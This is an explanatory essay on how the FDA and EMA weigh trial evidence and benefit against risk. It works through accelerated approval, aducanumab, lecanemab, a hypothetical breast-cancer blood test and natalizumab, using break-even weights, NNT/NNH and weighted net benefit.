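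A sponsor that enrols only people likely to respond to a drug will probably find a larger benefit, but the evidence then mainly supports approval for people like them. If the sponsor excludes older and sicker patients who will take the drug once it is on sale, their doctors may learn very little from the trial. The FDA asks sponsors not to exclude people without a scientific reason, such as a dangerous interaction with another drug.

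A trial's length can make a drug look better or worse than it is. If a drug relieves pain within a week but damages the liver after a year, a three-month trial will show only the benefit. The same trial would show only the harm of a drug that causes nausea immediately and prevents heart disease after five years. The FDA advises sponsors who expect a serious risk to plan a trial large and long enough to estimate both the risk and the benefit with enough precision.

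### Relative and absolute effects

A sponsor can report the same result as a relative or an absolute effect. Suppose a drug halves the risk of a heart attack and causes 5 serious bleeds a year in every 1,000 people who take it.

| Per 1,000 patients a year (invented figures) | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks without the drug | 40 | 4 |
| Heart attacks with the drug | 20 | 2 |
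| Relative reduction | 50% | 50% |
| Heart attacks avoided | 20 | 2 |
| Serious bleeds caused | 5 | 5 |
| Break-even weight | 4 | 0.4 |

The relative effect is 50% in both groups, but the drug is worth taking for high-risk patients if a bleed is less than four times as bad as a heart attack, and for low-risk patients only if a bleed is less than 0.4 times as bad.

Nobody can weigh "a 50% reduction" against 5 bleeds without knowing the number that was halved. The relative effect is still useful. If it is the same in every group, a doctor can multiply it by a patient's own risk to estimate that patient's benefit. The FDA asks sponsors to report both the relative and the absolute effect for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as a heart attack.

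### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

A trial's *endpoint* is the outcome it measures. A clinical endpoint reflects how patients feel, function or survive. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement, such as a blood test or a scan, that researchers use in place of a clinical endpoint because they expect it to predict one.

Surrogates save time. Cancer researchers can see within months whether a tumour has shrunk, but may have to wait years to find out whether patients live longer. But a drug may improve the measurement without helping the patient, for example because the tumour soon grows back or side effects cancel out the gain.

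The FDA can grant ordinary approval based on a validated surrogate, which is one with good evidence that it predicts clinical benefit. If the surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, the FDA can grant *accelerated approval*, a pathway it introduced in 1992 for serious conditions with unmet medical needs. The sponsor must still provide substantial evidence that the drug changes the surrogate. But it is less certain that this change will benefit patients, so the sponsor must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether it does.

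The FDA accepts this uncertainty because waiting for better evidence can also harm patients. Someone with an untreatable cancer may die during a four-year wait, whereas someone with a mild illness and a decent treatment loses little.

Prasad and Makary's favourite example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Deaths from the disease later fell so sharply that the drop shows in US national statistics. But imatinib is exceptional, and people cite it because they already know it succeeded. A better argument for accelerated approval would use the results of all the drugs that went through it.

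*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing this for patients on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. It examined 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020, and estimated that about 179,000 people got a drug earlier than they otherwise would have. These people gained about 76,000 years of life in total, an average of roughly five months each. The model extrapolates from median survival in trials, so the estimate is fairly rough, but it would have to be very wrong for the gain to be trivial.

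The average is misleading, though, because three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. Only 45% of the patients took a drug for an indication in which trials had found longer survival, and 17% took one for an indication that was later withdrawn. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That figure ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

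Critics also object that the confirmatory trials often come late or prove little. Naci and colleagues cite earlier research in which nearly half the indications granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. A company whose drug is already on sale has less reason to hurry, especially if it expects poor results. Many confirmatory trials also measure surrogates again. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* covers 38 drugs with accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017, and for 23 of them every required confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure of benefit.

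### How often cancer patients turn out to benefit

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, checked how often the benefit was later confirmed. Using public FDA data, they found 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2023, counting a drug once for each indication. They followed up the 46 that the FDA had granted by 2017, to allow more than five years for results. They counted a benefit only if a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

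Of the 46, 20 (43%) showed such a benefit, 19 did not, and 7 still had no results. Advocates of accelerated approval could fairly leave out the last 7, which would raise the success rate to 20 of 39, or about half. The study may also miss some real benefits, because in many cancer trials patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which can hide a difference in survival. But according to Oncology Nursing News' *Less Than Half of Recently Approved Cancer Drugs Show a Clinical Benefit*, the researchers relied on published survival and quality-of-life data, which could have made the drugs look better than they are.

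The FDA's decisions were more favourable than these results. It converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, including at least 9 for drugs that had not been shown to help patients live longer or better. Another 10 were withdrawn. Of all 48 conversions from 2013 to 2023, the FDA based 19 on survival and 28 on surrogate measures, mostly the time until the cancer got worse. It granted one despite a negative trial.

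For 30 of the 48, the regular approval was for a different indication from the original, often for patients at an earlier stage of treatment. A benefit in those patients doesn't show whether the drug helped the patients who got it first.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found similar results over a longer period, from 1992 to 2022. Of 102 confirmatory trials, 34 found a significant effect on survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found a significant effect on it.

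A doctor who prescribes a cancer drug soon after its accelerated approval should therefore assume at best a roughly even chance that later trials will show it helps patients live longer or better. Patients should know those odds before deciding, though many with no other options would still take the drug.

### Aducanumab

The most disputed accelerated approval of recent years was for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. It is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains and that many researchers believe helps cause the disease.

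In 2015 the drug's maker, Biogen, began two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE. They enrolled 3,285 people with early Alzheimer's, who received a placebo, a low dose or a high dose every four weeks. Treatment was supposed to last 18 months, but in March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted that the drug would fail. According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, the company announced six months later that this prediction was wrong and that the high dose had succeeded in EMERGE.

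The main endpoint was a score for memory, orientation and everyday abilities that runs from 0 to 18 and rises as the disease gets worse. In EMERGE it rose by 1.74 points on placebo and by 1.35 on the high dose. Decline was therefore 22% slower on the high dose, but the difference was 0.39 points, or about 2% of the scale. That is less than half a point, the smallest change a clinician can record in any of the six areas that make up the score.

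ENGAGE found no benefit. According to *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?*, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo, and the low dose did not help in either trial. A later exploratory analysis found that some patients on the high dose in ENGAGE had declined more slowly, as in EMERGE. But researchers who search a failed trial for a group that did well can often find one, so this result was little more than a reason to run another trial.

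The FDA's reviewers disagreed about EMERGE. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* quotes the clinical review, which called the trial's effect robust and "exceptionally persuasive" on several measures. The statistical review questioned whether EMERGE still counted as an adequate and well-controlled trial with a positive outcome. Only 55% of the participants in the two trials had completed them. The FDA consulted an advisory committee of outside experts, who voted against treating EMERGE alone as strong evidence that the drug worked.

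In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway. It used accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid in the brain, which the FDA judged reasonably likely to help patients. Biogen had to run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

The problem with this reasoning is that the FDA already had a trial, ENGAGE, in which aducanumab also removed amyloid, the surrogate, but patients did no better. *Public Policy Should Foster Alzheimer’s Treatment Availability*, a comment in favour of wider access, cites the consistent relationship between higher doses, lower amyloid and slower decline, and similar results from other antibodies. This is a respectable argument that amyloid matters, but it seems too weak to outweigh a large randomised trial of the drug itself.

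The harms were much easier to see than the benefit. In the two trials combined, 35% of patients on the high dose had swelling in the brain, and 19% had bleeding in the brain. About three-quarters of the swelling cases caused no symptoms, but about 9% of patients on the high dose had swelling with symptoms, and 6% left the trial because of swelling. Among carriers of the APOE4 gene variant, 43% had swelling.

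In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, so the trial never established whether patients benefited. The company said it was moving resources to its other Alzheimer's work and that its decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness.

### One trial or two

Aducanumab's two trials contradicted each other. The FDA has since announced that it will normally ask for only one.

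For decades the agency usually required two adequate and well-controlled trials, although since 1997 the law has also allowed it to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. They acknowledge the statistical case for two. If a drug does nothing, a single trial at the usual threshold has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring it, while the chance that two trials both do so is about 0.06%. But they argue that the difference matters mainly when companies test substances with little promise, and that modern biology gives better reasons to expect a drug to work.

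How much this matters depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. If 500 of them work, one trial each will produce 450 correct positive results and about 13 false ones, so fewer than 3% of the positives will be wrong. If only 100 work, there will be 90 correct positives and about 23 false ones, so 20% of the positives will be wrong. Requiring a second successful trial would cut that 20% to below 1%, but it would also reject 9 more drugs that work.

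So Prasad and Makary are right about drugs with well-understood biology, but the FDA would be wrong to apply their one-trial default to other drugs. They do say that the agency may still require two trials when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the outcome is a surrogate. They also argue that a second trial offers no protection if both are badly designed. That is true, but it is a reason to improve the design rather than to drop the second trial.

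Much of this change had already happened. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed all novel drugs the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. Patricia Zettler, an expert on FDA law, told STAT (*FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*) that critics already thought the agency relied on single trials too often. Other legal experts said it was unclear whether the FDA could set aside the two-trial standard altogether.

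The FDA's June 2026 draft guidance on substantial evidence is more cautious than the February announcement. It describes two main ways to win approval with one trial. A sponsor can support an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which would generally come from well-controlled trials in a closely related disease or of similar drugs. Without such evidence, the trial must be "highly persuasive", with a clinically meaningful endpoint, little missing data and consistent results across important groups of patients. The FDA may also require a stricter statistical threshold for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial, which addresses the problem in the calculation above.

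The draft also says that sponsors should use clinical endpoints when feasible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that this could signal a wider shift in the FDA's thinking on accelerated approval. For very rare genetic diseases, however, the FDA is becoming more flexible about evidence. In February, it proposed a separate framework for treatments made for individual patients, where a conventional trial may be impossible, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

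The June guidance is not binding, and the FDA invited comments on it until 22 September 2026. By then Prasad and Makary had both left their posts.

EMERGE would probably not have qualified as highly persuasive under the draft, because Biogen stopped it early and many patients didn't finish. But if Biogen had run only EMERGE, completed it and found the same 22% slower decline, the FDA would have had one positive trial, a plausible mechanism and falling amyloid levels, and nobody would have known that an identical trial could show no benefit.

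## Weighing benefit against risk at the FDA

Once the FDA accepts that a product works, its reviewers still have to judge whether the benefit outweighs the risks. They have no formula for this. To organize their reasoning, drug reviewers fill in a table called the Benefit-Risk Framework, and device reviewers work through a worksheet of nine questions.

### The framework for drugs

The Benefit-Risk Framework, which the FDA sets out in its drug guidance, has four rows:

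- analysis of the condition: how severe it is, how it progresses and which of its effects matter most to patients
- current treatment options: how well they work, how safe they are and which patients they fail
- benefit: how large and lasting the drug's effect is, and who gets it
- risk and risk management: how likely, severe and reversible the harms are, and what could prevent them

In each row, reviewers put the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in the other. They then write an overall conclusion that takes all four rows into account.

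Separating the evidence from the conclusions makes disagreements easier to locate. For aducanumab, the 0.39-point difference in EMERGE would go in the evidence column, and whether that difference matters to a patient would go in the conclusions column. Two reviewers could easily agree on the size of the difference but not on whether it matters.

The overall conclusion also has to address questions that involve benefit and risk together. One is whether patients can tell early on that a drug isn't helping them. Suppose a painkiller either works within a week or doesn't work at all, and damages the liver only after a year. Patients who get no relief can stop long before the damage begins, so almost everyone who runs the risk also gets the benefit. Another is whether the patients most prone to harm are also the most likely to benefit. If they are, excluding them makes the drug safer but also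 removes much of the reason to approve it.

### The worksheet for devices

Device reviewers answer these questions in order, according to the FDA's device guidance:

1. Is there any evidence of clinical benefit?
2. How uncertain are the benefits: low, medium or high?
3. Are the known or probable risks more than minimal?
4. How uncertain are the risks?
5. Do the benefits outweigh the risks?
6. Do they outweigh the risks in light of other considerations, such as patients' preferences and the lack of alternatives?
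7. Do they outweigh the risks if warnings, training or similar measures reduce those risks?
8. Do they outweigh the risks if the company collects more data after approval?
9. Is there any evidence of benefit for a modified indication?

If the answer to question 1 is "no", the reviewer skips to question 9. The answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 inform the answer to question 5 and never end the process. For questions 5 through 8, the reviewer can answer only "yes" or "unable to conclude", and the first "yes" completes the worksheet. The worksheet has no box for "the risks outweigh the benefits", and the FDA doesn't need one because it can refuse a device without proving that it does more harm than good.

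Question 9 is for devices that fail as proposed but might pass if they were indicated for fewer patients. If the reviewer answers "yes", the FDA tries to agree with the sponsor on a modified indication, and the reviewer starts again at question 1. If the reviewer answers "no", the FDA does not approve the device.

This order seems biased towards approval, because a device has four chances to pass and no later question can reverse a "yes". To guard against this, the FDA allows a reviewer to answer "yes" only if further considerations would not change the answer. A reviewer who knows about a safer alternative therefore shouldn't stop at question 5, but one who hasn't yet considered alternatives might.

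The guidance includes completed worksheets for four hypothetical devices. One, a support that holds another implant in place, passes at question 5 because it needs no extra surgery and its failure would have little effect. The implant with the 1% death rate passes at question 7, when the reviewer takes the surgeons' training into account. The memory implant passes only at question 8. The last device, a blood test for breast cancer, does not pass at any question.

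### A blood test that spares women a biopsy

The blood test is for women aged 40 or over whose mammogram shows a lesion classified as BI-RADS 4, for which doctors normally recommend a biopsy. Women who test positive have the biopsy immediately, while those who test negative can wait a few months and have further tests instead.

The sponsor tried the test on 400 such women and took biopsies from all of them, so it could see which results were wrong.

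| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 97 | 75 | 172 |
| Test negative | 3 | 225 | 228 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Without the test, all 400 women would have a biopsy, and 300 of them would turn out not to have cancer. The test spares 225 of those 300 a biopsy, but 3 women with cancer wait months for a diagnosis. The break-even weight is 225/3, or 75, so the test does more good than harm only if delaying a cancer diagnosis is less than 75 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

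Without disputing that weight, the sponsor pointed out that only 3 of the 228 women who tested negative (1.3%) had cancer. Women in the category below, BI-RADS 3, have about a 2% chance of cancer, and doctors usually advise them to wait. The sponsor reasoned that if a 2% chance is low enough to wait, 1.3% should be too.

This argument is sensible, but it rests on only 3 cancers. The guidance gives no confidence interval for the 1.3%. The standard Wilson method gives a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 3.8%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the sponsor's 2% benchmark. At 3.8%, almost 9 of the 228 women would have cancer, and the break-even weight would drop from 75 to about 25. If the observed rate stayed at 1.3%, the sponsor would need about 1,600 negative results, seven times as many as it had, to bring the top of the interval down to 2%.

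The FDA objects mainly to the benchmark itself and mentions statistical uncertainty only briefly. The 2% figure measures how often doctors miss a cancer when BI-RADS 3 patients wait, but not how much harm the delay does. Cancers in BI-RADS 4 patients might be more dangerous to leave alone, and the sponsor had no evidence that they weren't.

The sponsor also hadn't asked women what they would accept, and the FDA believes that patients usually have little tolerance for a delayed cancer diagnosis. Nobody can say whether 75 is a good ratio without knowing how much harm the delay does. The ratio is excellent if surgeons can remove the tumour three months later with the same result, but if the delay often lets a curable cancer spread, it is well worth doing 75 biopsies to avoid it.

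The later questions on the worksheet don't help the sponsor's case. The reviewer can't add a useful warning to the label or design a training programme, because nobody knows what happens to the women whose cancers the test misses. Collecting data after approval wouldn't be enough either, given how serious a missed cancer could be. The reviewer also finds no evidence of benefit for a modified indication, so the worksheet ends with "do not approve".

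That result is marked as interim. In the main text of the guidance, the FDA says only that it might find the test not approvable, and that it would probably consult an advisory panel first.

Refusal seems right on this evidence, mostly because the women already have a good alternative. A biopsy is unpleasant and can cause complications, but it finds cancer without delay. The sponsor could also fix most of the problems by running a larger trial, gathering evidence on how delay affects BI-RADS 4 patients and surveying women about what they would accept.

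### How severity, alternatives and uncertainty change the result

The heart failure monitor, which saved patients about three days in hospital but required two for the implant surgery, failed for nearly the opposite reason. The FDA had a fairly clear idea of its benefit, which was small. Compared with similar devices that needed no surgery, it had no benefit, because patients with the implant would spend about two more days in hospital.

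Two other actual decisions in the FDA's guidance show that the same amount of doubt can be acceptable for one device and not for another. One concerned a device for a very rare cancer that kills quickly. In its trial, the device seemed to work as well as the standard treatment but no better, and even that was somewhat uncertain. The FDA approved it because its side effects were less severe, which matters a great deal to patients with little time left.

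The other was a permanent birth control implant. It prevented pregnancy over two years and caused few adverse events. But doctors had trouble placing it in several women, and X-rays showed that it had fractured in a few. None of the laboratory or animal tests had predicted the fractures. The FDA refused to approve the implant because nobody knew what a broken one would do over decades, removing it would require surgery, and women had other safe and effective methods.

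The birth control implant arguably had the better trial results. It was not approved because its users were not ill and had good alternatives, so the FDA had little reason to accept the uncertainty about fractures.

The FDA reasons the same way about drugs. For serious rare diseases, for example, it may accept smaller trials, which give less precise estimates, as long as the sponsor still meets the legal standard for evidence of effectiveness.

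The FDA may approve a device with a very small and quite uncertain benefit if patients have no alternatives and the probable benefits still outweigh the probable risks. It may also tolerate more uncertainty about a novel device that addresses an unmet need, partly because later versions may be much better. That reason is harder to justify, since the first patients take the risk without getting most of the improvement.

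The FDA warns that its benefit-risk determination for one device may not suit a similar device later, because other products for the same condition have often become available by then. Two decisions that look inconsistent may therefore reflect differences in what was available when each was made.

### Lecanemab in the United States

Lecanemab (sold as Leqembi) is a good test of consistency because the FDA and its European counterpart judged it on the same trial. Like aducanumab, it is an antibody that removes amyloid from the brains of people with early Alzheimer's, and patients receive it by drip every two weeks.

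The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 because the drug reduced amyloid. Pink Sheet's *Eisai’s Lecanemab* reported that the drug had missed its clinical goal in a Phase II trial, and that the sponsor's six-month safety data covered fewer patients than international guidelines recommend. A much larger confirmatory trial was already available to determine whether patients benefited.

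That trial randomly assigned 1,795 people to lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months and used the same 18-point scale as the aducanumab trials. According to FDA slides (Buracchio, 2023, *Introductory Comments*), patients on placebo worsened by 1.66 points and patients on lecanemab by 1.21. The difference of 0.45 points (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67) means that decline was 27% slower on the drug.

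Lecanemab's benefit was hardly larger than the 0.39 points in EMERGE, and it fell to 0.39 when the FDA left out patients at sites that had suspended dosing during the pandemic. But the lecanemab trial ran to its planned end, and the other clinical measures also favoured the drug. No identical second trial contradicted the result, as one had for aducanumab.

The trial had some weaknesses. About 20% of patients on lecanemab and 16% on placebo had no final score. The FDA's reviewers calculated how poorly the missing lecanemab patients would need to have done to overturn the result, and found such poor outcomes implausible. Side effects may also have revealed who was on the drug. An analysis that left out scores recorded after those side effects suggested no systematic bias, although the reviewers accepted that it couldn't be conclusive.

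FDA's *Approval Package* (2023), which contains the agency's reasons for its decision, lists the harms of lecanemab. Scans showed brain swelling in 13% of patients on the drug and 2% on placebo, and small brain bleeds in 17% and 9%, respectively. Most of these patients had no symptoms. Brain haemorrhages over a centimetre across occurred in 6 patients on the drug and 1 on placebo. During the main trial, 6 patients on the drug and 7 on placebo died. Counting deaths in the trial's extension, the FDA identified three in which it couldn't rule out a role for lecanemab.

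The risk depended heavily on how many copies of the ApoE4 gene variant a patient had: none, one or two.

| Share of patients in the trial | No copies | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain swelling on lecanemab | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| Brain swelling on placebo | 0.3% | 2% | 4% |
| Swelling with symptoms on lecanemab | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Small brain bleeds on lecanemab | 12% | 14% | 38% |
| Small brain bleeds on placebo | 4% | 9% | 21% |

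People with two copies also seemed to benefit less. On the main scale they did no better than similar people on placebo, although two other scales favoured the drug.

In June 2023 an advisory committee voted unanimously that the trial had confirmed Leqembi's benefit. The FDA had asked the committee to discuss whether the benefit outweighed the risks, but not to vote on it. According to Alzforum's *FDA Grants Traditional Approval to Leqembi*, the members' main concern was safety.

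The FDA granted traditional approval on 6 July 2023. Its announcement describes a prominent warning about brain swelling and bleeding, and advice to test patients for the ApoE4 gene variant before treatment. People with two copies of the variant could still take the drug, but the FDA required further safety studies, including in that group.

### Lecanemab in Europe

A year later, the European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines came to the opposite conclusion, and on 25 July 2024 it recommended refusing lecanemab (EMA, 2024). The committee considered the difference between 1.21 and 1.66 points too small to outweigh the risk of serious side effects.

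The company asked for a re-examination and proposed to exclude people with two copies of ApoE4, which removed 274 of the 1,795 patients from the analysis. Excluding them lowered the rate of brain swelling on lecanemab from 12.6% to 8.9%. The benefit rose slightly, with scores worsening by 1.22 points on the drug and 1.75 on placebo.

On 14 November 2024 the EMA recommended approval for this narrower group. The European Commission, which makes the final decision, later asked whether new safety information changed this recommendation, and by 27 February 2025 the EMA had answered that it didn't.

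According to EMA's *Leqembi recommended for treatment of early Alzheimer’s disease*, the recommendation requires patients to have a brain scan before they start and before the 5th, 7th and 14th doses, and to get the drug through a controlled access programme. They also must not take it with anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots), whereas the FDA only advises caution. In the trial, 2 of the 79 people who took lecanemab with an anticoagulant had a large brain haemorrhage, compared with none of the 72 who took a placebo with one.

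### What the two agencies weighed differently

The agencies agreed on what the trial found but disagreed about how much half a point is worth and who should decide for the patients at highest risk.

By a rough calculation, lecanemab prevents a total of about 45 points of decline among 100 patients and causes about 11 extra cases of brain swelling. The break-even weight is 45/11, or about 4, so the drug would do more harm than good only if an average case of swelling were worse than about four points of decline, which is more than three years' worth at the rate seen on placebo. If people with two copies of ApoE4 are excluded, the figures are 53 points and 7.6 cases, and the break-even weight rises to about 7.

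Someone who thinks a case of swelling is as bad as five points of decline would therefore refuse the drug for the full patient group and then approve it for the narrower one, as the EMA did. Five points seems far too many, because most swelling causes no symptoms and goes away. The calculation leaves out larger haemorrhages and deaths, which would make the drug look worse but were rare.

The EMA more likely doubted the benefit. The calculation treats a difference of just under half a point in each of 100 people as a total benefit of 45 points. If half a point is too small for a patient or family to notice, perhaps 100 such differences are not worth much either. The FDA called the same effect clinically meaningful. One of its analyses suggested that the drug delayed decline by about five months, which sounds more impressive, but the agency's statistical reviewers warned against emphasising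 that figure.

The disagreement is mainly about whether the gap between the two groups keeps growing after 18 months, which the trial can't settle. If it does, a small difference would become a large one, and the FDA has the better case. The gap grew during the trial, but nobody knew how long that would continue.

For people with two copies of ApoE4, the FDA argued that the lack of benefit on the main scale could be due to chance. It noted that the group was small, the other scales favoured the drug, and there was no biological reason to expect the drug to fail in these patients. This is a fair point, since anyone who distrusted the favourable subgroup in ENGAGE, aducanumab's failed trial, should also be cautious about an unfavourable one here.

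But the case for excluding these patients holds even if they benefit as much as everyone else. They have about 29 extra cases of swelling per 100 people, so their break-even weight is only about 1.6. Because their extra risk is well established and their benefit is in doubt, the EMA's restriction is the better-supported decision. Question 9 of the FDA's own device worksheet is meant for this kind of restriction, although drug reviewers don't use that worksheet.

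The FDA would presumably answer that these patients can take the gene test, read the warning and decide with their doctors. That is a respectable position for a disease that steadily gets worse and has few treatments. Alzheimer Europe, which represents patients, nevertheless welcomed the EMA's approach because it excluded the people at greatest risk and still let the others decide for themselves.

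Lecanemab's US approval is easier to reconcile with the FDA's other decisions. The benefit was small, as it was for the heart failure monitor, but patients had no equally good and safer alternative. The FDA also approved the drug despite doubts about one subgroup, which were similar to its doubts about the blood test. Women with a suspicious mammogram could have a biopsy instead, whereas the older Alzheimer's drugs give modest relief and may not slow the disease at all.

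### Can a qualitative judgement justify anything?

The FDA writes in its drug guidance that the assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment by the Agency". One objection is that reviewers could use such a judgement to justify anything, deciding first and then filling in the framework to match. Lecanemab seems to support this worry, since one agency found half a point meaningful and the other found it too small. Either conclusion would have fitted into the last part of the framework without contradicting any number in the other rows.

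Written reasons have some value because other people can check them. The FDA's review of lecanemab (Leqembi) records that people with two copies of ApoE4 did no better on the main scale, so a doctor can decide not to prescribe it to them. Journalists at the trade publication Pink Sheet also went through the memos on the drug's accelerated approval. *Leqembi Phase II Missed Clinical Endpoint But Still Provided Support For Amyloid* reported that reviewers had used the Phase II trial's clinical results to support amyloid as a surrogate, not as direct proof that patients benefited.

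A reader can find weak reasoning in the blood test's worksheet. The reviewer rated the uncertainty about the benefits as high, partly because missed cancers might be more harmful in BI-RADS 4 patients. But that is uncertainty about harm, which the reviewer also counted under the risks. The main benefit is quite well measured. The trial's confidence interval implies that about 209 to 239 of the 300 women without cancer would avoid a biopsy. Correcting the mistake probably wouldn't change the outcome for the test, but nobody outside the FDA could have noticed it without the worksheet.

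People can check a benefit-risk decision only if they can see the reasons for it. The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, but in its device guidance it commits to including reviewers' reasoning in a public summary only in certain cases.

Published reasons also have a more basic limitation. Readers can use them to find false statements, missing evidence and decisions that contradict earlier ones, but can't show that a reviewer gave a harm the wrong weight if the reviewer never stated a weight. Neither the FDA's reasons for approving lecanemab nor the EMA's reasons for refusing it specify how large a benefit would have been enough for approval.

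So the objection is wrong about clear cases and mostly right about close ones. Careful writing could not have made the heart failure monitor look better than devices that did the same job without surgery. But for lecanemab, a competent reviewer could have defended either decision. The FDA says formal calculations can inform its decisions on complicated trade-offs like this, but not determine them.

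## Putting numbers on the trade-off

Several methods require people to state how much harm they would accept for a given benefit, which neither the FDA nor the EMA stated for lecanemab. The simplest method needs only trial results, while the more demanding ones need a patient survey or an estimate of the probability, before any testing, that the drug would work.

### Numbers needed to treat and to harm

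The *number needed to treat* (NNT) is how many patients must take a drug for one of them to avoid a bad event. The *number needed to harm* (NNH) is how many must take it for one to suffer a harm that he or she would otherwise have escaped. Both come from absolute risks:

NNT = 1 / (risk without the drug − risk with the drug)

NNH = 1 / (risk with the drug − risk without the drug)

In the earlier invented example, a heart drug prevented 20 heart attacks and caused 5 serious bleeds among 1,000 high-risk patients, so its NNT is 50 and its NNH is 200. Dividing the NNH by the NNT gives 4, the same break-even weight as before.

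Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, is a harder case because it prevents many moderate harms and occasionally causes a terrible one. People with the relapsing form of the disease have attacks in which symptoms such as blurred vision or weak legs appear and then partly or fully fade. The drug keeps certain immune cells out of the brain, where they cause the damage.

In the main trial, described in *A randomized, placebo-controlled trial of natalizumab for relapsing multiple sclerosis* (2006), investigators gave 627 patients natalizumab and 315 a placebo. After one year, patients on natalizumab averaged 0.25 relapses a year, 66% fewer than those on placebo, according to Relias Media's *Natalizumab Receives Accelerated FDA Approval For MS*. That implies about 0.74 relapses a year on placebo, a difference of about 0.49 per patient, so treating two patients for a year prevented roughly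 one relapse.

The FDA approved natalizumab in 2004. Its makers suspended sales in 2005 after a few patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills and leaves many survivors badly disabled. The drug returned in 2006 under a restricted programme, partly because patients demanded it, according to a case study by IMI PROTECT, a European research consortium that tested methods for weighing benefits and risks.

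When sales stopped, nobody could calculate a useful number needed to harm (NNH) because nobody knew how many other patients had the infection. Yousry, Major and colleagues (2006) then examined about 3,100 people who had taken natalizumab in trials and found three cases in all, a risk of roughly 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months.

Over 18 months, 1,000 patients on the drug avoid about 730 relapses (1,000 × 0.485 × 1.5) and one of them gets PML. The break-even weight is therefore about 730, so someone should favour the drug only if they think one case of PML is less bad than about 730 relapses.

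The risk estimate is based on only three cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. That puts the break-even weight anywhere from about 260 to 3,600. The calculation also ignores lasting disability, which natalizumab also slowed, and counting that benefit would make the trade-off more favorable to the drug.

### An antibody test changes the calculation

PML comes from the JC virus, which many people carry harmlessly. A blood test can detect antibodies to it, and people without antibodies have probably never caught it. In 2011 natalizumab's label began listing antibody status as a risk factor for PML.

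Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012) estimated how the risk differed between groups of patients. By then there had been 212 cases among about 100,000 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. That was twice the 2006 estimate but within its margin of error. Among patients without antibodies, the risk was at most 0.09 per 1,000. It was highest, at about 11 per 1,000, among patients who had antibodies, had earlier taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and were in their third or fourth year on natalizumab.

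If the drug prevents relapses equally well in everyone, 1,000 patients avoid about 970 relapses in two years. The break-even weight is then more than 10,000 for people without antibodies and about 90 for the group at highest risk. A patient who considers PML as bad as 500 relapses would take the drug if they were in the first group and refuse it if they were in the second.

The average risk of 2.1 per 1,000 therefore describes neither group well. The test made natalizumab a much better choice for some patients and a much worse one for others.

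### Weighted net benefit

NNT and NNH compare one benefit with one harm. Most drugs have several of each, so analysts need to add them up in a common unit. Weighted net benefit does this by multiplying each harm by a weight:

net benefit = benefits gained − (weight × harms caused)

If relapses are the unit and one case of PML counts as much as 100 relapses, the net benefit of natalizumab in 2006 for 1,000 patients is 730 − (100 × 1), equivalent to preventing 630 relapses. To include infusion reactions, an analyst would multiply their number by a much smaller weight and subtract the result. The method requires a rate for every outcome and a weight for every outcome except the one used as the unit.

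IMI PROTECT's *Weighted Net Clinical Benefit (w-NCB)* applied this approach to natalizumab, using weights from patient representatives. PML had a high weight but little effect on the result, because it was rare. Compared with interferon beta-1a, an older drug, natalizumab scored 1.041 on the evidence available when the company applied for approval and 1.013 on later evidence.

The consortium also calculated how common PML would have to be to cancel the benefits over placebo. Its main estimate was about 1.5 cases per 1,000 patients. It would take at least 12 per 1,000, or 8 times that estimate, to cancel the reduction in disability, and at least 18 per 1,000, or 12 times the estimate, to cancel the reduction in relapses.

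The margin is much smaller for the riskiest antibody group, which had about 11 cases per 1,000, nearly enough to cancel the reduction in disability. These patients still have fewer relapses, but a relapse can cause lasting disability, so adding the two benefits would count some harm twice. Natalizumab is a close decision for them, which a calculation for the average patient doesn't show.

### Multi-criteria decision analysis

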